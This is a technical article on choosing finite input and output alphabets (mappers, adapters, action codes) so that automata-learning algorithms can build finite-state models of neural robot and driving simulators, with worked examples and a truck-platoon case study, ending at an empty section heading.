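# Input and output alphabets for learning automata from continuous neural systems

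## Why automata learning needs a finite alphabet

Automata learning is a family of methods for building finite-state models of systems. A program called the learner runs sequences of inputs on a system, records the outputs, and uses them to build a diagram of states and transitions. The learner doesn't need access to source code or network weights. Engineers have applied these methods mostly to network protocols, bank cards and embedded control software, where the inputs form a short list of commands. A neural network that takes and returns real numbers or images has no such list, so someone has to define one before the learner can start.

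### The neural simulator as a black box

A neural simulator is a trained network that predicts an environment's next observation from past observations and actions. Much of the robotics literature calls it a learned world model. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a series of projects that use a neural simulator instead of a hand-built one to train and evaluate robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions.

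*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, a simulator that starts from one real camera image. At each step it takes an action, here a target position for the robot's gripper, and generates the next frame from that action and the earlier frames. The policy under test sees the generated frame and picks its next action, and this loop repeats for 30 seconds. The simulator's memory is a sliding window of at most 77 frames. For a learner, this simulator is a convenient black box. The input is an action, the output is a frame, and a reset means reloading the first image and emptying the window.

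People already run such simulators in bulk. Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 videos of eight policies, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard from real robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) searched for unsafe behaviour by editing hazards into the starting image and rolling the policy out in a video model. They then reproduced some of the bad outcomes on hardware. Both projects work by sampling, so even a thousand rollouts without a failure would not show what happens on an action sequence that nobody ran.

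A finite automaton of the simulator would close that gap, at least for the simulator. It has finitely many states and transitions, so a model checker (a program that tests a formal property against every path of a finite model) can cover all of them. If the automaton is small, a person can also read it. *Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017) describes a study in which De Ruiter and Poll learned automata from nine implementations of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, and found new security flaws in three. The automata had between 6 and 16 states. The one for a Java library had two paths to the exchange of application data, one of which was unexpected and allowed an attack. This result may not carry over to a network that emits video, and a property proved on the simulator's automaton might not hold for the real robot. The Gemini Robotics Team found that their simulator ranked policies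 well but predicted lower success rates than the policies achieved on the real robots.

Safety properties fit this kind of check best. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes a safety property as one stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen. In the formal definition in *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019), a property is a set L of infinite traces, and L is a safety property if every infinite trace outside L has a finite prefix with no continuation in L. "The gripper never enters the space above the hot plate" is a safety property, because a single frame with the gripper there violates it, whatever happens afterward. "The robot eventually puts the cup down" is not, because however long the robot has held the cup, it might still put it down later. Every run of a simulator is finite, so a run can refute the first property but never the second.

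### Mealy machines

The learner usually infers a Mealy machine, a finite-state model that produces one output for each input and moves to a next state. Formally, it is a tuple (I, O, Q, q₀, δ, λ), where I is a finite set of inputs, O a finite set of outputs, Q a finite set of states and q₀ the initial state. The transition function δ: Q × I → Q gives the next state, and the output function λ: Q × I → O gives the output. Two Mealy machines are equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every input sequence.

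Vaandrager's example has inputs a and b, outputs A, B and C, and three states that act like levels 0, 1 and 2 on a gauge. Input b raises the level by one, up to 2, and always returns B. Input a lowers it by one, down to 0, and returns C if the level was 2 and A otherwise. A learner sees only the input and output letters, not the level.

### Learning by queries

Nearly all current algorithms descend from L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 for automata that only accept or reject a sequence. *Model-Based Testing IoT Communication via Active Automata Learning* (2019) credits Margaria, Niese, and Shahbaz and Groz with adapting it to Mealy machines. The learner has two operations. An output query resets the system under learning (the black box), runs one input sequence and records the outputs. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton, the hypothesis, and returns either a confirmation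 or a counterexample, which is an input sequence for which the hypothesis and the system give different outputs.

The learner cannot see states, so it identifies them by their futures. Two input sequences u and u′ lead to the same state exactly when every continuation v produces the same outputs after u as after u′. No one can try every continuation. L* tries a few and keeps the results in an observation table, with a row for each prefix, a column for each suffix, and in each cell the last output of the prefix followed by the suffix. For the gauge, the first table has three rows, with ε standing for the empty sequence:

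| Prefix | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| ε | A | B |
| a | A | B |
| b | A | B |

The top row describes the initial state, and the other two describe the states reached after a and after b. The learner needs these two rows because a hypothesis must specify where each input leads, and the learner can find that out only by running the input and then testing what comes next. Here all three rows agree, so the learner proposes a machine with a single state that always returns A on a and B on b.

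That hypothesis is wrong, and the sequence bba shows it: the gauge returns C at the end where the hypothesis has A. L* adds bba and its prefixes b and bb to the table, together with their one-letter extensions. The rows for ε and b still look alike, but after one more b they part ways, since a then returns A in one case and C in the other. So the learner adds ba as a third column, and the rows separate. With identical rows written once, the nine prefixes fall into three groups:

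| Prefixes sharing a row | a | b | ba |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε, a, ba, bbaa | A | B | A |
| b, bba | A | B | C |
| bb, bbb, bbab | C | B | C |

There are now three distinct rows, one for each level of the gauge, and the table determines every transition. For example, the row for ba equals the row for ε, so input a at level 1 leads back to level 0. The hypothesis is correct. If the learner had not tried b in the initial state, or had tried it there but not at level 1, it would never have reached level 2 or observed a C. There is no way to tell in advance which input in which state will reveal new behaviour, so the learner tries every input in every state.

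Automata learning relies heavily on counterexamples. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) proves that if the only reply to a wrong hypothesis is "no", no algorithm can learn every automaton with a number of queries polynomial in its size. Counterexamples come from equivalence queries, which a black box cannot answer. In practice, the user replaces each equivalence query with a finite set of tests, and a hypothesis that passes them all may still be wrong. A test suite can be complete only if the user assumes an upper bound on the number of states.

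Passive learning uses no queries. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) presents three algorithms that work from a fixed set of recorded traces. A Moore machine is like a Mealy machine, except that its output depends only on the state. One of the three algorithms turns the traces into an incomplete machine and then completes it. Completion is the weak step, because a log of robot runs contains only what the operators happened to do, and the algorithm has to fill in the rest by some rule. An active learner runs the missing sequence instead. A neural simulator is a good candidate for active learning because it resets instantly and its runs cause no physical damage, though an action sequence far from its training data may produce frames that mean very little.

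### What each input symbol costs

The price of trying everything everywhere is known exactly for L#, one of the newer algorithms. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021), which introduced it, put the cost at O(kn² + n log m) output queries and at most n − 1 equivalence queries, equal to the best bound then known, for a machine with k inputs and n states and counterexamples of length at most m. Wissmann has since checked the constants in a proof assistant. L# needs at most

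(k + 1) · n · (n + 1) + (n + 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries of both kinds together. Most of this comes from the transitions. There are k · n pairs of a state and an input. Each pair takes one query to observe its output and up to n more to settle which known state it leads to, which makes k · n · (n + 1). A further n · (n + 1) is enough to keep the known states apart from one another, and the logarithm pays for a binary search through each counterexample.

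For the gauge, with k = 2, n = 3 and m = 3, the bound is 45 queries. Now suppose someone divides the gripper position of a robot simulator into ten values along each of three axes, so k = 1,000, and the automaton has 20 states and counterexamples of up to 50 steps. The bound becomes 420,547 queries. With twenty values per axis, it is 3,360,547. If each query takes ten frames, at the 15.3 frames per second that Jeon and colleagues report, the simulator would have to run continuously for about three days with ten values per axis and twenty-five days with twenty. These are worst cases and the sizes are invented, but the number of queries does grow in proportion to the size of the alphabet, which grows with the cube of the resolution.

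The bound also understates the work by counting each equivalence query as one. If the system has d more states than the hypothesis, a complete test suite must include all k^d sequences of d inputs. For k = 1,000 and d = 2, that is a million sequences, each of which must be run from many starting points. Vaandrager's rule of thumb in 2017 was that model learning works for fewer than about 100 inputs.

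With a real-valued input, k is infinite. The table needs a separate row for each action, even when two actions are nearly identical, so the learner never reaches a first hypothesis. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, but that is still too many, since one 32-bit number has over four billion bit patterns and a gripper position takes three such numbers. Real-valued outputs cause a different problem. The learner merges two prefixes into one state only if their rows match, and two camera frames almost never match pixel for pixel, so the learner treats nearly every prefix as a new state and n grows without end.

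Some algorithms accept infinite alphabets by labelling transitions with conditions, such as "greater than 5", instead of single symbols, but they still learn from examples. The table in *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) has entries only for a finite set of sample characters, and the algorithm generalises from those to conditions.

### Finite alphabets and repeatable answers

Usable software for automata learning exists, but few tools are actively maintained. In *LearnLib* (2025), Frohme, Howar and Steffen reviewed ten years of work on their open-source Java library of the same name and listed half a dozen other tools whose development had stopped or slowed. The only other tool they knew to be actively developed and maintained was AALpy. LearnLib supplies the learning algorithms, test generators, caches and parallel execution. The user has to supply both a way to access the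 system and the symbols for interacting with it. Frohme and colleagues note that a large number of inputs can easily cause performance problems. Their remedy is a procedure that groups inputs with the same behaviour, which works as long as a finite grouping exists.

The learner assumes a finite alphabet, but a neural simulator does not come with one. Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2013), in *Learning register automata*, called this assumption unrealistic even for many ordinary software systems, whose commands carry integers and strings. The standard solution is a mapper, a component between the learner and the system that translates a finite set of names into actual inputs and translates actual outputs back into names.

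The learner also requires repeatable outputs. In a Mealy machine δ and λ are functions, so the same inputs from the reset state must give the same outputs every time. Wissmann's version of L# includes a stuck state for outputs that no Mealy machine could have produced. A simulator like RoboWorld's can easily produce such outputs, because it makes each frame by removing noise from a random starting image, and two runs of the same actions begin from different noise. Fixing the random seed at every reset makes the frames repeatable, but the automaton then describes the simulator under only one draw of noise. Even with a fixed seed, outputs can contradict each other because two gripper positions that share a name can still lead to different outcomes.

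## How a mapper translates between learner and system

Engineers used mappers before there was a theory of them. *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues, 2012) mentions a project in which Dawn Song and colleagues learned the command protocols of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Song's group put an emulator between the learning software and the botnet servers to translate between symbols and network messages. Aarts, Jonsson and Uijen formalized this kind of component in 2010. The journal version is *Generating models of infinite-state communication protocols using regular inference with abstraction* (Aarts, Jonsson, Uijen and colleagues, 2015).

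### The definition

A mapper is a state machine of its own. Formally, it is a tuple (I, O, R, r₀, upd, X, Y, abstr), where:

- I and O are the concrete inputs and outputs of the system. Both sets may be infinite.
- X and Y are the abstract inputs and outputs. Both sets are finite, and the learner handles no other symbols.
- R is the set of mapper states, which may be infinite, and r₀ is the initial one.
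- upd: R × (I ∪ O) → R is the update function. It gives the next mapper state after each concrete input or output.
- abstr: R × (I ∪ O) → X ∪ Y is the abstraction function. It gives each concrete symbol an abstract name, with inputs going to X and outputs to Y.

Because abstr takes the mapper state as an argument, the abstract symbol for a concrete one can depend on what has happened since the last reset. The function only maps concrete symbols to abstract ones, but for inputs the mapper has to turn abstract symbols into concrete ones. Since many concrete inputs may share an abstract symbol, the mapper has to pick one. This step is called concretization, and the definition doesn't specify how the mapper should do it.

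In this invented example, a neural simulator of motorway driving takes an acceleration and predicts the distance to the car in front, in metres, one second later. The abstract inputs are *brake*, for any acceleration from −6 m/s² up to but not including 0, and *accelerate*, for any from 0 to 3 m/s². The abstract outputs are *shrinking* and *growing*. To tell them apart, the mapper stores the last distance r, which starts at r₀ = 30 because every reset restores a gap of 30 metres. For a new distance o, abstr(r, o) is *shrinking* if o < r and *growing* otherwise, and upd(r, o) = o. Inputs leave the mapper state unchanged.

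### One query, step by step

Suppose the learner wants to know what happens if the car brakes twice.

1. The learner sends a reset. The mapper sets its state to 30 and passes the reset on to the simulator.
2. The learner sends *brake*. The mapper picks a concrete input with that name, say −2.5, updates its own state (no change here) and passes −2.5 to the simulator.
3. The simulator returns 28.25. The mapper compares this with the stored 30 and sends *shrinking* to the learner.
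4. The mapper stores 28.25.
5. The learner sends *brake* again, and the mapper picks −2.5 again. The simulator returns 29.00, which is more than 28.25, so the learner receives *growing*.

The learner has now recorded that *brake, brake* gives *shrinking, growing*. This sequence of abstract inputs and outputs is the label trace of the run. Steps 3 and 4 must happen in that order, because if the mapper stored the new distance before comparing, it would compare each distance with itself.

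In this run the mapper labels 29.00 metres *growing*. If it had picked −4 for the first *brake*, the first distance would have been 29.00, down from 30, and the mapper would have labelled it *shrinking*. The label therefore cannot depend on the distance alone. A mapper without memory could still report fixed ranges such as "under 10 metres", but not trends.

In some mapper states, an abstract input has no concrete counterpart. Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues use a running example of a login procedure in which a user registers a name and password once and can then log in with them. Their mapper stores the registered pair and reduces the infinitely many possible logins to two abstract inputs, one for a correct login and one for a wrong login. Before registration there is no correct login, so if the learner sends that input, the mapper returns the symbol ⊥ ("undefined") without contacting the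 system.

### The adapter

A second component, the adapter, connects the mapper to the system. In the TCP experiments of Aarts, Jonsson and colleagues, it turned each concrete input symbol into a network packet and each packet from the system back into a concrete output symbol. The adapter raises an exception if it receives an unexpected packet, which never happened in these experiments. Both translations are injective, meaning that they never turn two different symbols into the same packet or two different packets into the same symbol, and neither depends on the history. The adapter therefore loses no information, and all the abstraction happens in the mapper.

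For a neural simulator, the adapter would pack an acceleration into the array that the network takes as input, run one step, and reload the starting image at a reset. Under the definition above, cropping a frame or estimating a distance from it belongs in the mapper, because many frames give the same estimate. An engineer can still put these operations in the adapter, but then the theorems below apply to the simulator together with its preprocessing.

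### The abstract machine and the way back

The mapper and the system look like a single machine to the learner. Let M be the Mealy machine of the system, possibly with infinitely many states. Each state of the abstract machine α(M) is a pair (q, r) of a system state q and a mapper state r. The abstract machine has a transition from (q, r) with input x and output y whenever some concrete input that the mapper names x in state r makes M, in state q, produce an output that the mapper labels y. The transition leads to the pair of states that M and the mapper reach after this step.

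The word "some" means that the abstract machine contains every choice the mapper could make, including those it never makes. After a reset and one *brake*, the driving example could be in any of infinitely many states, one for each acceleration in the range. The learner can find a correct Mealy machine for α(M) only if each abstract input sequence nevertheless gives exactly one output sequence and finitely many states are enough to describe all these sequences.

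The mapper can also translate the learner's hypothesis H back into concrete numbers. This produces the concretized model γ(H), whose states pair a mapper state with a state of H. The mapper converts each concrete input to its name, H outputs a label for that name, and γ(H) allows every concrete output that has this label. In the driving example, H outputs *shrinking* for the first *brake*, so after an input of −2.5 the concretized model allows any distance below 30 metres. If the simulator then returns 28.25 and the next input is again −2.5, the model allows any distance of at least 28.25.

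The central theorem connects the two constructions. Write M ≤ N if every run of M, meaning an input sequence together with its outputs, is also a run of N. Then:

if α(M) ≤ H, then M ≤ γ(H).

The mapper turns any concrete run of M into a label trace. That trace is a run of α(M), so by assumption it is also a run of H. Since γ(H) allows every concrete run whose label trace H produces, it allows the original run of M.

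This is an inclusion, so γ(H) may allow runs that M never produces. Equivalence requires the mapper to be output-predicting, meaning that it never gives two different concrete outputs the same label in the same mapper state. The label and the mapper state then determine the output. If H is also deterministic, γ(H) has exactly one output sequence for each input sequence. M has at least one, which by the inclusion must be the same, so M and γ(H) are equivalent. The login mapper is output-predicting because it passes the system's two outputs, OK and NOK, through unchanged.

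A simulator that returns real numbers cannot have an output-predicting mapper, because with finitely many labels, at least one label must cover infinitely many outputs. So for a neural simulator only the inclusion is guaranteed, and γ(H) is an envelope around the simulator's behaviour. How tight the envelope is depends on the labels, and it can be very loose. For example, the label "any distance below 30 metres" includes a collision.

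### Evidence from passports and network protocols

The published evidence for mappers comes from ordinary software. In the simplest case, Aarts, Schmaltz and Vaandrager (*Inference and Abstraction of the Biometric Passport*, 2010) used a mapper without memory to learn an automaton for a real passport chip. One of the chip's nine commands reads a file numbered from 256 to 511. According to the documentation, files 257 and 258 are readable after a basic security check and file 259 only after an extended one. The other 253 should never be readable. The mapper therefore gave the learner three file names, one for each group, and picked a random file from the named group each time. The learned automaton had 5 states and 55 transitions. Without the mapper it would have had 1,320 transitions, which matters because the chip accepts only about one message per second.

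To recover a concrete model, Aarts and colleagues replaced each transition for the unreadable group with 253 copies, one per file. They proved that this is correct if files with the same name always produce the same output and lead to equivalent states. The experiment did not establish that condition for every file. If a fault in the chip had made one of the 253 files readable, choosing files at random could have missed it.

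Early evidence that mappers work on a larger scale came from SIP, a protocol for setting up internet phone calls. Aarts, Jonsson and colleagues used an implementation of SIP in the conventional network simulator ns-2. *A Theory of History Dependent Abstractions for Learning Interface Automata* (Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager, 2012) gives the size of the learned model as 29 states and 3,741 transitions, or 129 per state. The model also has 17 variables that hold integers, strings and other data. A plain automaton with one state for each combination of values would be far too large for any learner.

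This mapper does need a memory, which consists of six state variables according to Radboud University's description of the case study. SIP messages carry three relevant parameters, and for each one the mapper stores the value from the first Invite message (the request to start a call) and the value from the most recent message. The researchers chose these variables after monitoring the learner's queries. They saw that the implementation stores the same values, because it uses the first set to identify the connection and the latest set to write its reply.

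The sequence and acknowledgement numbers in TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, have very large ranges, so the mapper reduced them to classes such as "valid". For the TCP server in Windows 8, Aarts, Jonsson and colleagues matched four states of the learned model to states named in the TCP standard, including "listen" and "established". Earlier experiments had used a simulated TCP. The researchers built a tool called tcp-learner to learn from real implementations, according to Radboud University.

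In all three cases people designed the mapper by hand, from documentation or from observed behaviour. Aarts, Jonsson and colleagues accept this because, in a black-box setting, information about how the component manages its data has to come from outside. For SIP that information amounted to six variables. The memory of a neural simulator is a window of frames or a long vector of numbers, and no standard specifies which few quantities it tracks. A designer can guess that the last distance matters, as in the driving example, but the simulator may also react to the closing speed, the road surface or an artefact in the image.

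### Labels that lose information

The original theory gave its main result for output-predicting mappers only. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager removed that restriction in 2012 to allow what they call forgetful abstractions, which overapproximate the system. In place of equivalence they use input-output conformance, or ioco, a relation from software testing. A system T conforms to a specification S if, after every trace σ of S, each output that T can produce is one that S allows:

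out(T after σ) ⊆ out(S after σ).

Silence counts as an output here, so a system fails if it returns nothing when S requires an answer. The relation is one-way, so the system doesn't have to produce every output that S allows. For example, the simulator conforms even if it only ever returns 28.25 metres and the concretized model allows any distance below 30 metres. The system may also accept inputs that S doesn't include, and after such an input it may do anything.

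The 2012 theory also replaced Mealy machines with interface automata, which treat inputs and outputs as separate steps. A single input can then have several possible outputs, or none. The motivating example is a website that sends a temporary password to users who have forgotten theirs. The same request can produce any of a huge number of passwords, so no deterministic Mealy machine describes the site, but a mapper can give all the passwords the label "temporary password". In principle the same approach works for a simulator that starts each frame from fresh noise, if every frame it could return gets the same label and the later labels don't depend on which frame it returned. The second condition may be hard for a video model to meet, because small differences between frames can grow over a long rollout.

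### Learning purposes

In the same paper, the user can restrict which inputs the learner explores by supplying a learning purpose, an automaton that runs alongside the learner and determines which inputs it may send at each point. In one example, the purpose makes the learner wait after each input until the system stops sending output. If the mapper gives several concrete inputs the same name, such as *brake*, the purpose must allow either all of them or none, and those it allows must lead to equivalent states of the purpose.

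For a neural simulator, a learning purpose could exclude action sequences that never occurred in the training data, for which the predicted frames may be worthless. This would also save queries, but the resulting automaton would describe the simulator's behavior only on the permitted inputs. If the purpose forbids *accelerate* while the gap is shrinking, the automaton contains no information about how the simulator responds when a driver does that.

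### Tests that depend on the mapper's choices

In the original scheme, a test replaces the equivalence query. The learner derives a long abstract test sequence from the hypothesis H, the mapper turns it into concrete inputs, and H passes if the returned labels match its predictions. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager objected that the result then depends on the mapper. If the mapper always picks the same concrete input for the same name and history, a wrong hypothesis can pass.

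In the driving example, suppose the mapper picks −2.5 m/s² for every *brake*. Two brakes after a reset then always give *shrinking, growing*, and a hypothesis that predicts this will pass the test no matter how often the learner repeats it. But with gentler braking of −0.5 m/s², the simulator returns 27.25 metres and then 25.00, so the gap is still shrinking after two brakes. The hypothesis is wrong for gentle braking, and a mapper that always picks −2.5 m/s² will not expose the error, which is a serious omission in a safety analysis.

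Random choice is an improvement. The passport study used it, as did Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues, who added that more research was needed to find out whether it tests hypotheses well. Random values will probably catch the braking error, because gentle braking takes up a fair part of the range. They are much less likely to hit a fault that appears only between −3.10 and −3.11.

The remedy in Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager is to test the concretized model γ(H) directly against the system. A test generator that can handle data receives γ(H) and chooses the concrete inputs itself, for instance from both ends of the braking range. If the system returns something that γ(H) does not allow, the mapper translates the failed run into a label trace and gives it to the learner as a counterexample. If the system really does conform to γ(H), then α(M) also conforms to H, so the mapper can pass the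 confirmation on to the learner. (The proof needs some technical conditions, chiefly that γ(H) never falls silent where H would still produce an output.)

In the example, the generator would soon try −0.5 twice. After the first distance of 27.25, γ(H) requires at least 27.25, but the simulator returns 25.00. The learner receives *brake, brake* with the answer *shrinking, shrinking*, which contradicts its earlier record of the same two inputs. No Mealy machine fits both records, so a person or a program has to split *brake* into a gentle and a hard version.

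With the concretized model, a single tool, the generator, chooses the test values, and engineers can measure what it has covered. In the original scheme, the learner chose the names and the mapper chose the numbers, which made good coverage measures very hard to establish. The tests are still incomplete, because there are infinitely many accelerations between −6 and 0 and the generator can try only some of them.

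### Action codes

So far, each abstract input has stood for a single concrete one, but engineers often want one name for a whole sequence. When Chalupar and colleagues learned models of handheld card readers for internet banking, they used one abstract input to stand for the sequence of a USB command, a four-digit PIN and a press of the OK button. Vaandrager and Wißmann developed a theory for this kind of translation in *Action Codes* (2023).

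An action code assigns to each abstract action at most one non-empty sequence of concrete actions, and none of these sequences may be a prefix of another. In one of Vaandrager and Wißmann's examples, the letters a and b stand for the digit sequences 141 and 142, so a receiver cannot know which letter is coming until the third digit. With Mealy machines, each element of a sequence is an input paired with its output, so the next input can depend on the previous output. "Lower the gripper until it touches the table, for at most ten steps" would be an adaptive code of this kind. Vaandrager and Wißmann knew of no case study that had used one.

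The component that carries out the code, called an adaptor, must be able to complete the requested action whatever the system returns. It also translates between abstract and concrete actions, so it does more than the adapter in the TCP experiments. The adaptor and the system together behave like a contracted machine that takes one step per code word. A theorem much like the one for mappers holds here. If a model N can match every step of the contracted machine, then a concretized version of N can match every step of the system. The concretized version allows arbitrary behaviour wherever the code does not apply.

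Vaandrager and Wißmann describe their theory of action codes as "orthogonal" to mappers and suggest combining the two. A mapper loses information by merging symbols, whereas an action code groups symbols over time and loses nothing within a group, because each abstract action corresponds to only one concrete sequence, outputs included. If *brake* means ten frames of braking and each frame gets one of two labels, there are 1,024 possible label sequences, and the code needs a separate abstract output for each one that can occur. The adaptor also requires a finite code, so it cannot work directly with real-valued outputs. A neural simulator would therefore need a mapper to turn its outputs into labels, followed by an action code to group them. A second mapper could then reduce each group of ten labels to one, for example by outputting *shrinking* if the gap shrank in any of the ten frames.

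## Choosing input symbols for continuous actions

The definition of a mapper leaves concretization open, so an engineer has to decide what the system receives for each abstract input, usually a value and a duration. In the driving example, *brake* could mean −2.5 m/s² for one second every time, or a new random value between −6 and 0 m/s² for half a second each time. The learner can only send actions that some symbol stands for, so if no symbol produces an emergency stop, the automaton will not contain one.

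### Combinations of values

The simplest alphabet is a grid. The engineer picks k levels for each dimension of the action and creates a symbol for every combination, so d dimensions give k^d symbols. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also need a finite list of actions, and the same growth occurs there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that moves along two axes, where k levels per axis make k² actions.

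| Dimensions | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels | One dimension at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 100 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 125 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 78,125 | 10,000,000 | 15 |

Robot arm actions commonly have seven dimensions: three for the position of the hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. Even two levels per dimension make 128 symbols, which exceeds Vaandrager's rule-of-thumb limit of about 100 inputs.

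The standard way to avoid this growth in reinforcement learning is to have the policy choose each component of the action independently, but this doesn't help an automata learner. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) did this with five levels per dimension, so its policy needed only 5d probabilities for d dimensions. An automaton still needs a transition for every combination the learner may send, because the effect of braking and steering together does not follow from the effect of each alone.

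The last column of the table comes from a cruder idea that does carry over. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) used the full grid with three levels for most of its simulated robots. For a manipulator arm it used a "diagonal" scheme, in which each action drives one actuator fully forward or backward and leaves the rest at zero. Adding an action for standing still gives 2d + 1 symbols. With these symbols, the learner never moves two joints at once. It can alternate between them quickly, but the automaton will not include faults that require both to move simultaneously.

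### One fixed value or a random one

The mapper can assign each input symbol a fixed value. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, did this for a car's automatic transmission modelled in Simulink, a conventional simulation program. Waga used only the extremes of the throttle range (0 and 100) and the brake range (0 and 325), which gives four symbols. His tool, FalCAuN, learns a Mealy machine, searches it for violations of a requirement and replays any it finds on the Simulink model.

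On average, the best version of FalCAuN found violations of more requirements than Breach, an established search tool that could choose any value in the two ranges. The time limits differed, with four hours in total for FalCAuN and 15 minutes per requirement for Breach, but the result still suggests that a few extreme values can be effective. They suit a requirement like "the speed stays below 120", which full throttle is most likely to break. They are less suited to one of Waga's requirements, that at some point between steps 5 and 20 the speed is below 50 or above 60. To break it, the car has to stay between 50 and 60 throughout those steps, which all-or-nothing pedals allow only by alternating between extremes. Waga concedes that Breach may find violations that no sequence of his four symbols can produce.

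With fixed values, the automaton describes the system only under those k actions. The inclusion theorem for mappers still holds, but only for the system restricted to those actions. A proof that the speed stays below 120 would therefore cover every sequence of full and zero throttle, but none that includes half throttle. However, fixed values remove one source of contradictions, since the same abstract inputs always produce the same concrete ones.

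A mapper that draws random values from a range can reveal that the range is too wide, but the smaller the part that behaves differently, the more draws this is likely to take. In the driving example, suppose that in one state the simulator misbehaves only for accelerations between −3.10 and −3.11. A uniform draw from the six-unit range of *brake* lands in this interval once in 600 attempts on average, so a 95% chance of finding it takes about 1,800 draws in that state. Testing an automaton with hundreds of states this thoroughly would take that many draws in each state.

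Random values also conflict with caching. Learning tools often save time by storing the answers to earlier queries, so if the learner repeats *brake, brake*, the cache returns the old labels and the simulator never receives new values. An engineer who wants random values has to bypass the cache for at least some queries. The mapper should also log the values it draws, because otherwise no one can reproduce a contradiction.

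### How long an action lasts

A neural simulator advances in fixed steps, so each symbol lasts a whole number of steps. Longer symbols let the learner reach distant situations with short sequences. With four symbols that each last one second, there are about a million possible sequences for ten seconds of driving. If each symbol lasts 250 milliseconds, there are about 10²⁴.

The duration also affects the labels. Two one-second brakes at −2.5 m/s² took the gap from 30 metres to 28.25 and then to 29.00, and the mapper output *shrinking, growing*. If a single *brake* lasts two seconds instead, the simulator passes through the same distances, but the mapper receives only the last one, compares 29.00 with the stored 30 and outputs *shrinking*. The longer symbol hides the moment when the gap began to grow, and it could hide a brief collision in the same way.

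Short durations partly make up for a coarse choice of values. A car that alternates between full and zero throttle every tenth of a second behaves much like one at half throttle, because its speed responds slowly. If each symbol lasts five seconds, the same alternation makes the speed swing up and down. An alphabet can include both long and short actions, but offering h durations for every value makes it h times as large.

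### Inputs outside the tester's control

Some inputs come from the environment. In the driving example, the learner sets the acceleration of one car, while the speed of the car in front might come from a recording. If every reset restarts the same recording, the runs are repeatable, but the automaton describes the system's behavior only under that recording. If the recording changes from run to run, the same sequence of braking inputs can produce different output labels. Adding the speed of the car in front to the output label would show why the outputs differ, but they would still differ, and a Mealy machine allows only one output sequence for each input sequence. The engineer could instead let the learner choose the speed of the car in front, which would triple the size of the input alphabet if there were three speeds to choose from.

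Commercial neural simulators can have such inputs built in. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 generates a 3D world frame by frame while a user moves through it with a keyboard and types commands to change the scene. According to a DeepMind article quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026), the company's language model Gemini adapts each prompt to the surrounding scene and "monitors and steers the scene" between the user's inputs. For an outside tester, this steering is an extra input that no symbol controls. Adapting the prompts is also a problem, because the simulator may receive different text from what the tester sent.

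### A complete example: two trucks in a platoon

Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems*, describe all of these decisions for one system, a platoon of two trucks. A platoon is a line of vehicles in which each follower automatically keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Graz University of Technology has a platooning testbed with remote-controlled model trucks. They learned the automaton from a Simulink model of this testbed with one leader and one follower, which is a conventional simulator that includes a controller.

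The learner controlled only the leader's acceleration, which could range from −1.5 to 1.5 m/s². The mapper turned each of six symbols into a fixed acceleration held for a fixed duration. Each time step lasted 250 milliseconds.

| Symbol | Acceleration (m/s²) | Time steps | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fast-acc* | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 s |
| *slow-acc* | 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 s |
| *const* | 0 | 2 | 0.5 s |
| *const_l* | 0 | 8 | 2 s |
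| *brake* | −0.7 | 2 | 0.5 s |
| *hard-brake* | −1.5 | 2 | 0.5 s |

The leader's direction of travel, which changes in curves, is also an input to the simulation, but the learner does not control it. Aichernig and colleagues recorded it along with the distance between the trucks and both speeds, but didn't use the direction for the labels.

For each input symbol, the test program took one sample for the learner, half a time step before the next input began. This was 375 milliseconds after the start of a short input and 1,875 milliseconds after the start of the long one. Each input therefore had exactly one output, as a Mealy machine requires.

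The mapper gave each sample one of eight labels. If the leader's speed was negative, the label was *reverse*. Otherwise the label depended on the distance, which the researchers had divided into seven ranges. The lowest range, below 0.43 metres (the length of a truck), had the label *crash*.

*Crash* and *reverse* were trap outputs. Once the mapper had produced either, it returned the same label for every later input until the next reset. All situations after a crash therefore produce the same output, so the learner merges them into a single state without further work to distinguish them. Aichernig and colleagues assumed that platoons do not drive backwards, so *reverse* marks runs outside the scope of the model. *Crash* marks the event they were looking for, and they had no interest in what happened afterwards.

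#### What the learner found

The researchers ran about 260,000 tests on the Simulink model in 841 learning rounds, each of which ended with a new hypothesis. About one in every 90 tests produced a collision, for a total of 2,841. The final hypothesis had 6,011 states and was still incomplete. Learning stopped when the tests reached a preset limit, and further tests could have revealed more differences. The state space was too large for a complete model, partly because a label like "this range of distances" covers many situations with different futures.

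The researchers added the symbol *const_l* to the original alphabet after inspecting the first automata by hand. These automata were not yet correct, but they showed that collisions were more likely after the trucks had driven at constant speed for several time steps. The long input makes tests reach such situations more often. It has the same effect as four *const* inputs in a row, which is eight steps at zero acceleration. A random test with the original five symbols has only a 1 in 625 chance of choosing *const* four times in a row, whereas a test with all six chooses *const_l* one time in six.

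#### The network trained on the traces

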